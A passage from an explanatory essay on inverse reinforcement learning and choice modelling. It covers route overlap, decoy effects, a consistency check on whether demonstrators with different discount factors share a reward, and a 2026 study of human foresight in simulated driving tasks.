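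Researchers who study route choice face this problem constantly, because two routes that share most of their roads are nearly the same option. Tran and colleagues describe several corrections, such as adjusting a route's utility for its overlap with other routes or letting the unobserved influences on similar routes be correlated. They also warn that a flexible reward can absorb the effect of an option being unavailable. For example, if the observer doesn't know that a bridge was closed, drivers will appear to dislike it.

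Decoys cause a different kind of failure. In experiments that Huber, Payne and Puto published in 1982, adding an option that was clearly worse than one of two existing options, but not the other, made people more likely to choose the option that beat it. No model with fixed payoffs and random shocks allows this in a one-off choice, because in such a model a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. Many later experiments found the same effect, but Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported in 2014 that it appears mainly when numbers describe the options and mostly disappears when people see pictures or try the options themselves. The effect may therefore matter more for choices between phone contracts than between meals.

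### Which false assumptions show up in the data

Rolland and colleagues' method allows a partial check of its assumptions because it has more equations than unknown values. In the earlier example with 100 states and 5 actions, the policies of two demonstrators who share a reward must satisfy 301 restrictions. If the policies violate any of these, some part of the model is wrong. With only two actions, there is just one restriction, regardless of the number of states.

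To see what the check can detect, recall that if two demonstrators share a reward and transition probabilities, subtracting one version of the reward formula from the other gives

λ log(π1/π2) = T_a w − d

where w and d are functions of state. The observer can solve for value functions whenever some w and d satisfy this equation. The check therefore tests only whether the difference in behaviour could come from different values for the next state. It doesn't test where those values came from.

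Present bias passes this check, as does any other form of discounting that depends only on how far away a payoff is, if the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time. The demonstrator still adds an immediate payoff to some value for the next state, and w absorbs the difference. Any difference in how much two people like being in particular states also passes, because d absorbs it. In the workshop:

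| What is really true | Does the check detect it? |
|---|---|
| One owner chooses more randomly than the other | Yes |
| One owner especially dislikes repairing a good machine | Yes |
| One owner dislikes all repairs more | No |
| One owner takes pride in a good machine | No |
| The far-sighted owner is present-biased | No |
| Both owners believe that half of repairs fail | No |
| The observer has the wrong discount factors | No |

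Even when the check fails, it doesn't show which assumption is false. The cases in the first two rows both make the gap between the owners' log-odds depend on whether the machine is good or worn.

A third demonstrator makes the check stricter, because if the first two determine the reward, the observer can predict the behaviour of anyone else with a known discount factor. Even when the discount factors are unknown, few combinations fit three or more demonstrators, as Yao and colleagues found. But the extra test may have little statistical power. For example, the observer who treated the present-biased owner as an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 inferred the wrong payoffs. From those payoffs, the observer would predict that a third owner, with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.5, repairs a worn machine 26.3% of the time. She actually repairs it 26.6% of the time, and detecting the difference would take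 tens of thousands of recorded choices.

Changing the menu provides a more direct test. If γ is known, a noisy-optimal demonstrator's choices from the full menu predict all her choices from smaller ones, so the model is wrong if her actual choices differ from the prediction. This test would reveal both the decoy effect and the mistake about the mechanics.

### Evidence from people's behaviour

A brief search turned up no study that used people's different discount factors to recover a reward they share. The closest was *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which varied how far ahead its model plans. It used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method trains several planners on a single reward. In the road-crossing task, the planners count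 rewards explicitly over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and use a learnt estimate for everything later. A further model sets each planner's weight in each situation.

On held-out episodes, the combined model gave the highest probability to the participant's actual action 65% of the time in the road-crossing task and 72% of the time in the highway task. A standard method that assumes unlimited planning did so 55% and 63% of the time. This suggests that allowing foresight to vary helps predict what people do.

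It is weaker evidence about what they want. A model that copied people's actions without inferring any reward did better still, at 69% and 79%. Kim and colleagues also assume the shared reward without testing it. They set an explicit shaping term in their model to 0, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the learnt reward can itself contain shaping. As a check, they compared their reward with the one learnt by the standard method and found average correlations of about 0.75 in the first task and 0.86 in the second, but two methods can agree this closely and both be wrong about people's tastes.
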